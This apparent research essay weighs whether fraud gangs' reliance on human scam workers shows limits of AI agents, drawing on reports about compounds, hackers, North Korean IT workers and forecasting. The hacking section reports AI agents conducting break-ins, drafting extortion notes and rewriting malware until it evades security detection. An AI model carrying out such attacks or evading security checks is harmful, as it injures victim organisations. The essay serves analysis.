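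Victims also ask to see a person, and gangs were apparently still hiring for video calls in late October 2026. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a Telegram advertisement that offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work in Pakistan from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories".

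These checks will probably keep some people in fraud for as long as banks and victims insist on them, however good AI becomes at conversation. But they don't explain the halls full of people typing. A gang that needed people only for checks could hire a few human models and pay a launderer, and Le reports that Chinese businesses already sell laundering services on Telegram.

### Buildings, ransoms and routine

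Many scam compounds began as casinos and hotels. When the pandemic emptied them, the criminal groups behind them needed another income and converted the buildings, according to CSIS. In some Southeast Asian countries, scams bring in the equivalent of 40 to 50 per cent of formal GDP, and part of the money goes to corrupt officials and other elites.

If a gang replaced 300 people with software, it could move out of its compound, and the landlord would lose the rent. Landlords and the officials who protect them therefore have a reason to dislike automation, though it is hard to see how they could prevent it. The gang also has a reason to stay, because the captives it already holds cost little to keep.

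Gangs also make money from the workers themselves. "My family paid 40 thousand USD to help me get out of Myanmar," one insider told Gressel and colleagues. Gangs also impose fines and debts, and often show workers a contract only after they arrive, according to UN Geneva (2026). They would lose this income if they replaced workers with chatbots. But gangs also pay volunteers, which they would have little reason to do if this income were the main reason for keeping people.

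A gang with no old investments is the best test of whether such investments keep people in these jobs. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that starting a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, using second-hand phones and computers, and scripts and data bought on Telegram. The founder would have no building to fill and no captives to ransom, yet Hieu still assumes a staff of 15.

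Habit is a more plausible explanation than sunk cost. Hieu said the founders of these small operations had brought what they learned in Cambodia's scam centres. A manager who has spent years running teams of people who work from scripts will probably start another team, at least until a competitor using software is visibly making more money. Amerhauser and Goodwin found that newcomers can buy packaged tools and even find potential employees through criminal service providers, so the old way of working is also the easiest to copy.

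### Where the workers went after the raids

Gressel and colleagues predicted that police pressure would eventually push gangs towards automation, and the crackdowns of 2025 and 2026 were an early test of that prediction.

In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a compound near the Thai border where about 20,000 people had worked. Some 1,500 fled to Thailand, according to AFP's *Raids on Myanmar scam hubs trigger recruitment rush for other centres* (2025). A Chinese scammer at a compound three kilometres away told AFP that a few hundred others had arrived there, attracted by salaries of up to $1,400 a month. He also said that armed groups had "sold" unemployed scammers to other gangs for up to $70,000. AFP could not establish whether these scammers were captives or willing workers whose skills the gangs were paying for. If the figure is roughly right, some gangs considered an experienced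 scammer worth much more than cheap labour.

KK Park was only one of around 30 compounds along that border, PBS reports, and thousands of its workers scattered to other scam companies. A worker quoted in *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) said one company there had already rented a new building nearby and planned to move its remaining staff.

Cambodia began a larger crackdown in July 2025. Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026) found evidence of state intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds it had identified, and of mass releases or escapes at seven more. Some managers knew the police were coming. "They said the police are coming and put us on a bus," one survivor recalled. Gangs did not always keep the people they moved. A woman trafficked from East Africa at 16 said her captors beat her, drove her to another place and eventually abandoned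 her and other victims at night.

A raid in October 2025 reportedly removed the foreign workers from a 21-storey complex in Sihanoukville known locally as the Twin Buildings. By late November, reporters saw hundreds of young Cambodians working there, according to VOD's *Scam Networks Turn to Young Cambodians as Crackdown Intensifies*. One worked 12-hour shifts sending messages in Spanish through a translation app, for $600 a month and accommodation. Another connected with South Koreans on social media and handed each one to a Chinese manager. Two women had to find "customers" in New Mexico using Google Translate, and one quit because nobody replied.

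After losing much of its workforce, this gang hired new people to send scripted greetings and pass on the replies, which is the easiest part of a scam for AI to do. They were paid, and at least one of them was free to leave, so neither ransom nor forced labour explains why the gang wanted them. They also had no access to the money. Perhaps a person adding contacts by hand attracts fewer platform bans than a bot does. But a gang that was still using Google Translate in January 2026 had probably not tested the latest AI agents and rejected them. It seems more likely that its managers needed staff quickly and hired people because that was the method they knew.

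Jacob Sims, who researches these networks, told VOD that he doubted the Cambodian government's actions had caused the change. He thought that news of Thai strikes, American sanctions and Chinese enforcement had made foreign workers wary of coming. Whichever explanation is right, the gang found more people even though its labour supply had shrunk.

Other gangs moved abroad. In October 2026, police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over an operation that had rented a hotel since June and brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. Le reports that it ran romance scams on people in six places, including Japan and the United States. In the first months of that year, Sri Lanka arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for alleged cybercrime. The Nation's *Cambodia scam centres grow despite crackdown, Amnesty says* reports that Stephanie Baroud, an INTERPOL analyst,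 said Cambodia's scam centres appeared to be breaking into smaller networks in residential areas.

None of these reports describes a gang that replaced its lost workers with software. This is only weak evidence that no gang did, because such a gang would look much like one that had closed. The hotels and job advertisements are better evidence because they show what some gangs chose when they had to rebuild.

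The raids may even have made people easier to hire. Cambodia's crackdown left thousands of foreign workers on the streets of Phnom Penh, according to NPR's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026). The consultant Mark Taylor told NPR that scam bosses are trying to recruit these workers because they already have the skills, and that some are desperate enough to consider it. Others advertise themselves on Telegram, where analysts at the Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group, have seen more CVs from scammers listing the languages they speak, the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed.

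Police pressure could still lead gangs to automate if it made workers scarce across the region or reached the bosses. Taylor said Cambodian authorities had arrested forced workers while leaving most owners and managers alone. Gangs have therefore not yet faced the conditions under which Gressel and colleagues expected them to automate.

### What automation would do to trafficking

Jetton told Bloomberg in February 2026 that he had not seen AI reduce trafficking into Southeast Asia, but he expected gangs to need fewer "worker bees" over time. He pointed out that bringing people into one country, trafficking them to another and bribing officials takes a lot of work. INTERPOL (2026) puts the profits of AI-enhanced fraud at 4.5 times those of traditional methods. That gives gangs a reason to adopt AI, but not necessarily to give up their workers, because fraud committed by a captive using ChatGPT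 could also count as AI-enhanced.

AI also helps gangs find those captives. Baroud told Bloomberg that job advertisements for scam centres used to contain mistakes that gave them away, but that a gang can now generate a realistic one in seconds.

"We cannot really say that AI will end trafficking," Baroud told Ang. She expects AI to reshape it, with gangs using their trafficking networks for other purposes. INTERPOL's *Crime Trend Update* (2025) notes that the routes to scam centres can also carry drugs, firearms and protected wildlife. The victims may also change. CSIS cites UN research which found that gangs were shifting from seeking people with language skills to seeking people who could develop software.

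Automation might also weaken the pressure on gangs. Governments have often pushed for raids after their own citizens were kidnapped or killed. Ling Li, the researcher who expects AI to take over more of the scam, warned Ang that governments may lose interest once fewer of their citizens are at risk. The police would also find it harder to get inside information, because fewer workers would escape to provide it.

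## Do hackers and legal businesses divide the work in the same way?

If AI couldn't carry out long tasks on its own, people would still do those tasks in every trade that uses AI, not just in scam compounds. Hackers are a useful comparison because they ignore the law, like fraud gangs, and breaking into a network takes many dependent steps, sometimes over days. Legal businesses have to pay wages and can't hold captives, so if cheap forced labour explains why the gangs still use people, companies should already have handed similar conversations to AI.

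### Hours of AI work, minutes of approval

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group divided the work. People chose the targets. Claude explored each network, looked for weaknesses and waited for a person's approval before exploiting them. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

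Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which met with scepticism, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The estimate was based partly on the number and speed of Claude's requests, which peaked at several a second. Measuring work by counting requests will attribute most of it to AI, even if the few decisions people made were the hardest part.

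Claude's ability to continue its work over several days is better evidence about long-horizon agency. It kept separate records for several targets and could resume an operation days later without a person reconstructing what had happened. The group's own software did part of this by storing the state of each attack and managing the move between phases. But a scam gang could build similar software, and keeping track of Martin's daughters and savings is presumably easier than keeping track of a company's network.

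Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Unlike a hacker, who can try a password to see if it works, a closer can't test a promise on Martin before making it.

### What hackers keep for themselves

By September 2026 some hackers were supervising AI much less closely. In most of the break-ins that Anthropic described that month, AI carried out the attack or coordinated other AI agents that did. Some operations ran for hours or days against several victims with little human input. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

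A Russian espionage group went further in a task with unusually clear feedback. Its agents checked whether security products detected the group's tools, and rewrote any that were detected until they passed. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The agents could keep repeating this cycle because each test showed whether a tool had been detected. A groomer has no comparably clear test of whether a target such as Martin is falling in love.

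In these cases people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. Other hackers were using agents for much the same steps at the time, so close human control doesn't reliably show that agents couldn't have done the work.

Hackers have also used AI to help demand money. In the summer of 2025, a criminal extorting at least 17 organisations had Claude study the victims' stolen financial records, work out how much each could pay, and write the ransom notes. Anthropic reported that some demands exceeded $500,000. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists chatbots that communicate with victims among attackers' uses of AI after a theft, but gives no cases. An extortionist has an easier job than a closer because the victim doesn't have to trust him. Still, this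 evidence makes it less likely that criminals keep AI away from large payments on principle.

All this evidence comes from cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable. In March 2026 Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to problems with reliability and operations. Most attackers it observed used AI to produce text, code or media, and still made the decisions about targets and deployment themselves. Attackers may have changed their habits over the following months, or the autonomous cases may still be exceptions. Either way, Microsoft's explanation supports part of the argument from the payroll, because Microsoft attributes the slow adoption of agents partly to their unreliability.

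### The 832 accounts

A larger sample gives a better idea of what ordinary hackers do with AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

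About 67 per cent of the accounts used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 per cent used it for moving through a network after breaking in. That work requires attackers to adapt to whatever they find. Someone who applied the argument from the payroll to these figures might conclude that AI couldn't yet do it. But Claude was already doing it for the Chinese espionage group in September 2025, about halfway through the period. Few attackers had adopted a use of AI that demonstrably worked. (Some of the others may never have got into a network, in which case they had no occasion to try.)

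The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more low-skilled attackers using AI during live operations. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

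Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They use "orchestration" to mean building software around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. The Chinese espionage group scored the maximum of 100 even though it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts.

The evidence for this is weaker than the sample of 832 accounts suggests. The catalogue has no entries for orchestration, so the study couldn't count how many accounts used it, and the argument relies heavily on that one espionage group. The risk score also includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so attackers who hand more work to AI tend to score higher by definition. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) adds that more sophisticated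 attackers may deliberately avoid Anthropic's models, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

Still, differences in orchestration could plausibly lead two groups, scam gangs included, to get very different amounts of work from the same model.

### Hired faces

North Korea's remote workers resemble scam operators more closely than hackers do. The North Korean government places thousands of them in IT jobs at Western companies under false identities and takes an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of what they bring in, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). Each worker has to keep up the false identity with colleagues for as long as the job lasts.

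Nisos' *DPRK employment fraud operation* describes a cell of up to 22 operatives who sent at least 166,893 job applications in about nine months and received at least 76 offers. That is one offer for roughly every 2,200 applications, and it means each operative sent about 28 a day, including weekends.

AI then does much of the job. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that about 80 per cent of these workers' use of Claude was consistent with active employment, and that they seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without it. In one sample request, a worker asked what a colleague meant by "we had our first picnic of the season". Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found AI chatbots also helped workers to hold several jobs at once.

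Anthropic may have overestimated how much they depended on AI, because people don't ask a chatbot about things they can already do. The sample requests were also small, such as explaining a piece of code or suggesting a reply to a client. A person still kept the job going from one day to the next, much as a scam operator does when using ChatGPT. This fits the argument from the payroll, at least for the models of 2025.

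In one North Korean IT worker cell, people still handle the job interviews. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) includes an account from a researcher who talked their way into the cell's private chat groups and found the work split between "callers" and developers. Callers, who speak good English, attend interviews and client meetings, while developers do the technical work. One new caller, known as Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never been interviewed, but she was due to meet a client's chief executive within days of arriving. ChatGPT had written her persona's life story, including a timed five-minute introduction, and she supplied the face and voice, like the models who make video calls for scam compounds.

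North Korean workers used AI filters to disguise themselves in video interviews until employers began asking candidates to make various movements or to criticise Kim Jong Un. Teams then hired people from countries such as Iran, Syria and South Africa to sit the interviews, according to Hong (2026), *북, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지*, a Korean summary of NBC News's reporting. At least 14 Iranians have taken such work since 2024, some after being offered $500 a month, and at least two of them received formal job offers from American companies. Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) includes a message in which a recruiter asked a candidate about being "comfortable working under someone else's identity".

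Americans sell similar help. Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* describes a man who attended company meetings for a North Korean worker and shared a $75,000 job. The FBI says such workers also pay Americans to verify false identities, give fingerprints and take urine tests, which no chatbot can do.

So North Korean teams hired more people to appear in interviews while AI was improving quickly, because employers had tightened their checks. AI's limits still played a part, since a perfect face filter would have passed those checks. But an interview is a short task, and its difficulty doesn't show whether AI can manage a long one.

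These teams also hire people for reasons other than needing a face. The FBI reports that they pay freelancers, usually in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do the actual job. They also pay people to fill in as many job applications as possible by hand. AI can easily fill in forms, so this looks much like the gang in Sihanoukville that hired young Cambodians to send greetings. According to the FBI, teams hire help to avoid detection and hold more jobs at once. Low wages are probably another reason.

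### Where companies brought people back

Customer service conversations usually last minutes, so they need little long-horizon agency, yet some companies that automated them have changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

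Commonwealth Bank in Australia had a similar experience in the summer of 2025. It announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision and apologised. The staff union said calls had been increasing. Both companies were using the AI of 2024 or 2025, so their difficulties are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a company can find it needs people for short, simple conversations, and that managers can make the mistake of automating too much or too little.

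In sales and debt collection, the type of AI has mattered more than the length of the conversation. An agent trained on real sales conversations did about as well as human staff, while a general model and the Chinese lender's scripted callers did worse.

Some people use companion chatbots for a year or more, and the companies that run them don't employ a person for each user. Nobody expects a chatbot to appear at an interview, and a dull reply does the company almost no harm.

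Software development is the opposite case, with skilled staff, high wages and good feedback from automatic tests. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A change counts towards that figure even if the person gave only brief guidance, so people may have done less than 88 per cent of the work. Cheap labour can't explain why Google keeps these people, since it would save a great deal if agents could make the changes alone. The figure is therefore some of the best evidence here that AI still falls short, though it doesn't show whether AI struggles with long tasks or with judgment.

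### Which difference matters most?

The table compares these cases with the grooming and extraction stages of a scam. Feedback is clear if whoever does the work soon learns whether it succeeded. The cost of a mistake is how much one bad decision harms whoever runs the operation. An interview counts as high because failing one wastes a rare chance at a job, while a grooming message counts as low because victims forgive most slips and gangs expect to lose most of their leads. All the entries are rough judgments.

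| Work | Length | Feedback | Cost of a mistake | Human identity needed | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins: carrying out the steps | Long | Clear | Low | No | Mostly AI, in the autonomous cases |
| Break-ins: choosing targets and using the results | Short | Unclear | High | No | People |
| North Korean workers: interviews | Short | Unclear | High | Yes | People, with AI help |
| North Korean workers: daily work | Long | Clear | Low | No | People, with AI help |
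| Customer service at Klarna | Short | Clear | Low | No | Mostly AI |
| Companion chatbots | Long | Unclear | Low | No | AI |
| Software at Google DeepMind | Long | Clear | High | No | AI writes most code, people steer |
| Scams: grooming | Long | Unclear | Low | Sometimes | People, with AI help |
| Scams: extraction | Long | Clear | High | Sometimes | People, with AI help |
| Sales | Short | Clear | Low | No | Mixed |
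| Debt collection | Long | Clear | Low | No | Mixed |

Excluding the two mixed cases, a rule that assigns long tasks to people and short ones to AI correctly predicts who does the work in five of the remaining nine. Unclear feedback also predicts five. The need for a human identity predicts four, or six if "sometimes" counts as yes. How serious a mistake would be predicts the most, at seven.

Nine cases are too few to settle the question. Tossing a coin for each case would get at least seven right about 9 per cent of the time, and at least one of four independent sets of tosses would do as well about 31 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the judgments in the table. Google can reverse most bad code changes, so someone could reasonably call those mistakes minor, which would reduce the number right from seven to six. The cases aren't independent either, since several come from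 Anthropic's investigators and two from the same scam compounds.

The comparison is more useful for testing the claim that people do the long tasks everywhere. AI agents carry out break-ins that last days, and companion chatbots talk to the same people for months, so the claim is false. People also still handle some short tasks, such as brief interviews and quick decisions about targets.

Serious consequences for mistakes don't rule out a weakness in AI, because people would have less reason to check a system that never made any. But the pattern suggests a problem with reliability more than an inability to keep going. In the example of the invented closer, a slightly higher failure rate lost the gang more money than the AI saved. A hacker who lets agents explore a network but personally decides how to use the stolen data may be making the same calculation.

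The consequences of mistakes don't explain why people still do the grooming and the North Koreans' daily work. Both are long tasks in which most mistakes do little damage, so they are the best support the comparison offers for the argument from the payroll. But they also have the cheapest workers, with captives doing the grooming and state-controlled staff or low-paid freelancers doing the North Koreans' work. The Chinese dating-app studio, which had to hire its workers, gave most of the chatting to Claude.

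## How far should this evidence move a forecast?

Someone who learns that gangs still use human closers should become a little more doubtful that AI can do a closer's job. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. That size depends mainly on how likely gangs would be to keep using people even if AI could do the work, and nobody has measured that.

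### From 50 per cent to 43

This example assumes that a forecaster, before looking at fraud, gives a 50 per cent chance to the claim that AI can run the extraction stage reliably. If the claim is false, we assume that outsiders would find only people doing the job 98 per cent of the time. The other 2 per cent allows for a gang that automates the job badly, or an investigator who mistakes a person for software. If the claim is true, we assume that outsiders would still find only people 75 per cent of the time.

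When outsiders find only people, the probability of the claim becomes

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.43

So the forecaster drops from 50 per cent to 43. If outsiders instead found a gang that had fully automated extraction, the same rule would give

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.93

The two changes are unequal because a gang can leave a working system unused for many reasons, such as fear of theft or habit, but it can't keep making money with a system that doesn't work. Full automation is 12.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, while finding only people is just 1.3 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

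The 75 per cent could come from guessing that there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one gang would have automated extraction by now, and a 50 per cent chance that outsiders would have noticed. Together, these guesses give a 25 per cent chance of seeing automation and a 75 per cent chance of not seeing it. Outsiders could easily miss it because interviews and threat reports are poor ways to find operations that have few workers or run on open-weight models. Gangs might also choose not to automate extraction because a slightly higher failure rate at this stage would cost them more than the AI would save.

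Someone who accepts the payroll argument would raise both guesses. If each were 90 per cent, outsiders would find only people 19 per cent of the time, so their failure to find automation would be much stronger evidence.

| Chance of finding only people if AI can do the job | Belief after finding only people | Belief after finding full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 71% |
| 75% | 43% | 93% |
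| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 19% | 16% | 98% |

The size of the change also depends on the starting belief. With the original 75 per cent, finding only people lowers a forecaster's belief from 20 per cent to 16, or from 80 to 75. The chance of a false alarm matters most when somebody reports automation. If that chance is 2 per cent, a report of fully automated extraction raises a 50 per cent belief to 93 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the same report raises the belief only to 71 per cent, so such a report would deserve careful checking.

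Applying the rule again for every new account of a human closer would be a mistake. Ten applications would lower the forecast to 6 per cent, but ten gangs that keep their closers for the same reason provide little more evidence than one.

A forecast of AI progress in general should move even less, because extraction is only one job. Suppose the broader claim that AI can handle long, open-ended work also starts at 50 per cent. Suppose AI is 70 per cent likely to be capable of extraction if that claim is true, and 30 per cent likely if it is false. Finding only human closers then lowers the probability of the broader claim to 47 per cent.

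### How long gangs take to adopt a tool

A gang can't have rebuilt its business around a model that came out last month. How long gangs took to adopt earlier tools gives a rough idea of the delay.

| Use | Tool available | Common among gangs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2024 | 13 to 25 months |
| Reply drafting | March 2023 (GPT-4) | 2024 | 9 to 21 months |
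| Live face-swapping | About 2021 | By late 2024 | Up to about 4 years |

The 2024 dates come from Gressel and colleagues, who found that LLMs became the gangs' main tool for writing text that year. When they asked about AI, at least three-quarters of the insiders described face-swapping on short video calls. Gangs may have been swapping faces for years before anyone asked, so four years is an upper limit.

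Adoption also took time. C4ADS describes a 2024 advertisement for an engineer to build SCRM Champion. The developers wanted the software to translate messages with ChatGPT and five other services, translate them back into the original language, and let users send a text to "customer service" for checking before the target saw it. The last two requests suggest that the developers didn't fully trust the translations. The gang in Sihanoukville was still using Google Translate more than a year later.

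As a guide to automation, these delays are more likely to be too short than too long. They may be too long because the first version of a tool isn't always good enough to use. But all three tools help existing workers, so a gang can adopt them without reorganising, and the table leaves out anything that gangs haven't adopted yet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept up a false friendship for a week in Gressel's experiment, came out in February 2025. The Chinese dating-app studio had Claude chatting with thousands of people 14 months later. Eighteen months after the model's release, nobody had reported a scam compound doing the same.

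Suppose that, once AI can do extraction, the chance that outsiders still find only people doing it halves every 18 months. Finding only people then lowers a 50 per cent belief that AI can do the job, and lowers it more the longer AI is supposed to have had the ability. The belief falls to 20 per cent if the claim is that AI has had the ability for three years, to 33 per cent if the claim is 18 months, and to 47 per cent if it is three months.

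Fraud gangs' continued use of human closers in late 2026 is therefore fairly good evidence about the AI of 2023 but almost no evidence about the newest models. This is a serious weakness because AI is improving so quickly. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, they grow 32-fold in 18 months.

### Does slow adoption show that AI is weak?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that there are many steps between what AI can do and its effects on society. Someone has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They report that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than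 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a forecaster should expect to find people in these jobs long after AI can do them, and 75 per cent may be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same logic when GPT-5 disappointed people, telling readers that this was no reason to find their view more convincing, since it had never depended on progress stalling.

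In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace. It says Narayanan and Kapoor draw their examples from the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, while 76 per cent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. If the most aggressive users also set the pace in crime, at least one reckless gang should already have automated whatever AI can do, and the 75 per cent should be much lower.

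In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) goes further and calls slow diffusion an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell in advance who will be any good. An AI that could do a person's job would be easier to take on, he says, because it could read the company's files in minutes and every copy would be as good as the one already tested.

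Scam compounds give some support to Patel's argument. They can train a stranger who speaks no English to be an operator within weeks, so they clearly know how to absorb new workers. An AI that could learn the job from the same playbook should be even easier to absorb, partly because it wouldn't have to be guarded. But Patel is asking whether AI can replace a whole worker, who learns on the job and copes with whatever happens. An AI that can't do all of that could still be able to talk a victim into paying.

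The compounds partly support both of the other views. ChatGPT reached all 34 insiders within about two years of its release, much like the informal spread among doctors. But gangs haven't reorganised around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the long delays at that stage. If the AI Futures Project is right, compounds are also probably the wrong place to look for the limits of AI, and the Chinese studio is a better one.

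Slow adoption doesn't settle the wider dispute about AI's importance. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly and is less reliable than its abilities suggest, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which is the scammer's central skill. The persuasion experiments cast some doubt on this but don't refute it. Claude misled quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did, but those persuaders weren't trained. Another AI system beat coached debaters, but they were arguing about policy, and when the researchers slowed the system down, it only matched them. If the prediction is right, gangs might keep human closers indefinitely, because an AI that merely equals a closer saves a gang very little at that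 stage.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk, the two camps agreed that AI could outscore the best people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still not reliably book a flight in 2029. They thought so mainly because a long tail of rare errors is hard to handle. A system can do well on average and still, in its worst cases, behave far worse than any person would. Both camps expected AI to be useful sooner where a person can check the work, which fits the way operators use ChatGPT. They disagreed about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work.

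### How it compares with other evidence

Gangs' staffing is more realistic than any test, but it is also slower and harder to interpret. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Evidence | Realism | Delay | Noise | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs' staffing | High | One to two years, or more | High | Low |
| Benchmarks | Low | Days | Low | High |
| Controlled trials | Medium | Months to a year | Medium | Low |
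| Time horizons | Medium | Weeks | Medium | Medium |

Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, but a high score may mean little outside the test. Narayanan writes in the *AI as Normal Technology* slides that "model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful." A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. For a closer's job, a reliability measure would be more useful than an average score, because one bad promise can lose a victim who was about to pay.

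Controlled trials test AI on real people, but the stakes are small and the results take time. The model that wrote the messages in Gressel's trial came out in February 2025, and the paper appeared that December. The trial also had only 22 participants, so its result is much noisier than those of the persuasion experiments, which had thousands. Time horizons come out within weeks of a model's release, but they depend on rough estimates of how long tasks take people, and some apparent successes turn out to be illegitimate.

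A single good trial can outweigh the evidence from staffing. Suppose an AI does well in an experiment on collecting real debts, and this result is twice as likely if AI can run extraction as if it can't. A forecaster who had dropped from 50 per cent to 43 because of the staffing evidence would rise to 60. Forecasters can get more from gangs' staffing by using it to check old forecasts. If tests suggested in 2024 that AI could do a job, and no gang or company was using it for that job by 2028, the tests probably missed something.

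### What people predicted

In 2023 Schneier expected LLMs to remove the limit that labour places on scams. LLMs have probably reduced the labour needed for each victim, but gangs were still advertising for chatters more than three years later.

Frank on Fraud's *How A Fully Automated Pig Butchering AI Scam Factory Might Work* said that full automation could happen in 2026. It imagined an operation of three to five people in which AI would handle each victim from the first message to the last payment, though a person might step in for the richest victims or for video calls. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI at the time, but the post predicted that "when the math tips, the AI machines will take over". By late 2026 AI was probably cheaper than a newly bought captive, yet no published case matched the description. That counts a little against the idea that price was the only obstacle.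 But the post also notes that such an operation would have no compound to raid and could be anywhere, so the prediction could have come true without anyone detecting it.

*The Industrialization of Deception*, from the industry group Global Anti-Scam Alliance, also made predictions for 2026. It predicted that AI would remove warning signs such as spelling mistakes, and raise the number of scam attempts the average Mexican faces each year from 86 in 2024 to hundreds or thousands. The first prediction was likely to come true, since gangs were already using ChatGPT to polish their messages. A repeat of the Mexican survey would test the second. OpenAI's lead scams investigator, Jack Stubbs, saw "an evolution rather than a revolution", according to Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. The most common misuse he sees is still translating victims' messages and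 drafting the next reply.

In March 2026 INTERPOL warned that AI agents can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns by themselves. This claim about ability may well be true of simpler frauds, but nobody has yet published a case of a gang leaving a whole romance-baiting scam to AI agents.

Gressel and colleagues have the best record so far. They expected gangs to automate the opening and grooming stages first and to keep people for extraction, and the cases of 2026 broadly follow that order. But they gave no date, and neither did Ling Li when she told Ang that AI "may eventually" take over the later stages, so no delay can prove either prediction wrong.

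Hiring alone would also be a misleading guide to how useful AI is in radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since hired 55 per cent more radiologists, but has also adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Hinton was right that AI would be useful for reading scans.

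These predictions mostly got the direction right and the timing wrong, which is a reason to assume a longer delay between AI being able to do a job and gangs using it. If the chance of still finding only people in the closers' job halves every three years after AI can do it, instead of every 18 months, then finding human closers lowers the probability that AI has had the ability for 18 months to 42 per cent instead of 34. Each year without automation is weak evidence that AI can't do the job, but also evidence that gangs are slow to adopt it.

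### What to measure next

The number of victims per worker would be the most direct sign of how much of the work AI is doing. One former worker told Insurance Journal that he had to keep at least 10 "clients" going at a time, while Koorimannil chatted with more than 100 people a shift. They ran different scams in different compounds, so the gap doesn't show a trend. A better measure would count only people an operator had been chatting with for over a week, because opening messages inflate the total. An operator with 1,000 such people would have 54 seconds for each in a 15-hour shift, too little to read a chat and answer it properly, so AI would have to be writing most of the messages. A smaller rise could come from stock replies or a shortage of staff after a raid. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that the software gangs buy can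 track employees' performance, so leaked or seized records might already contain these figures.

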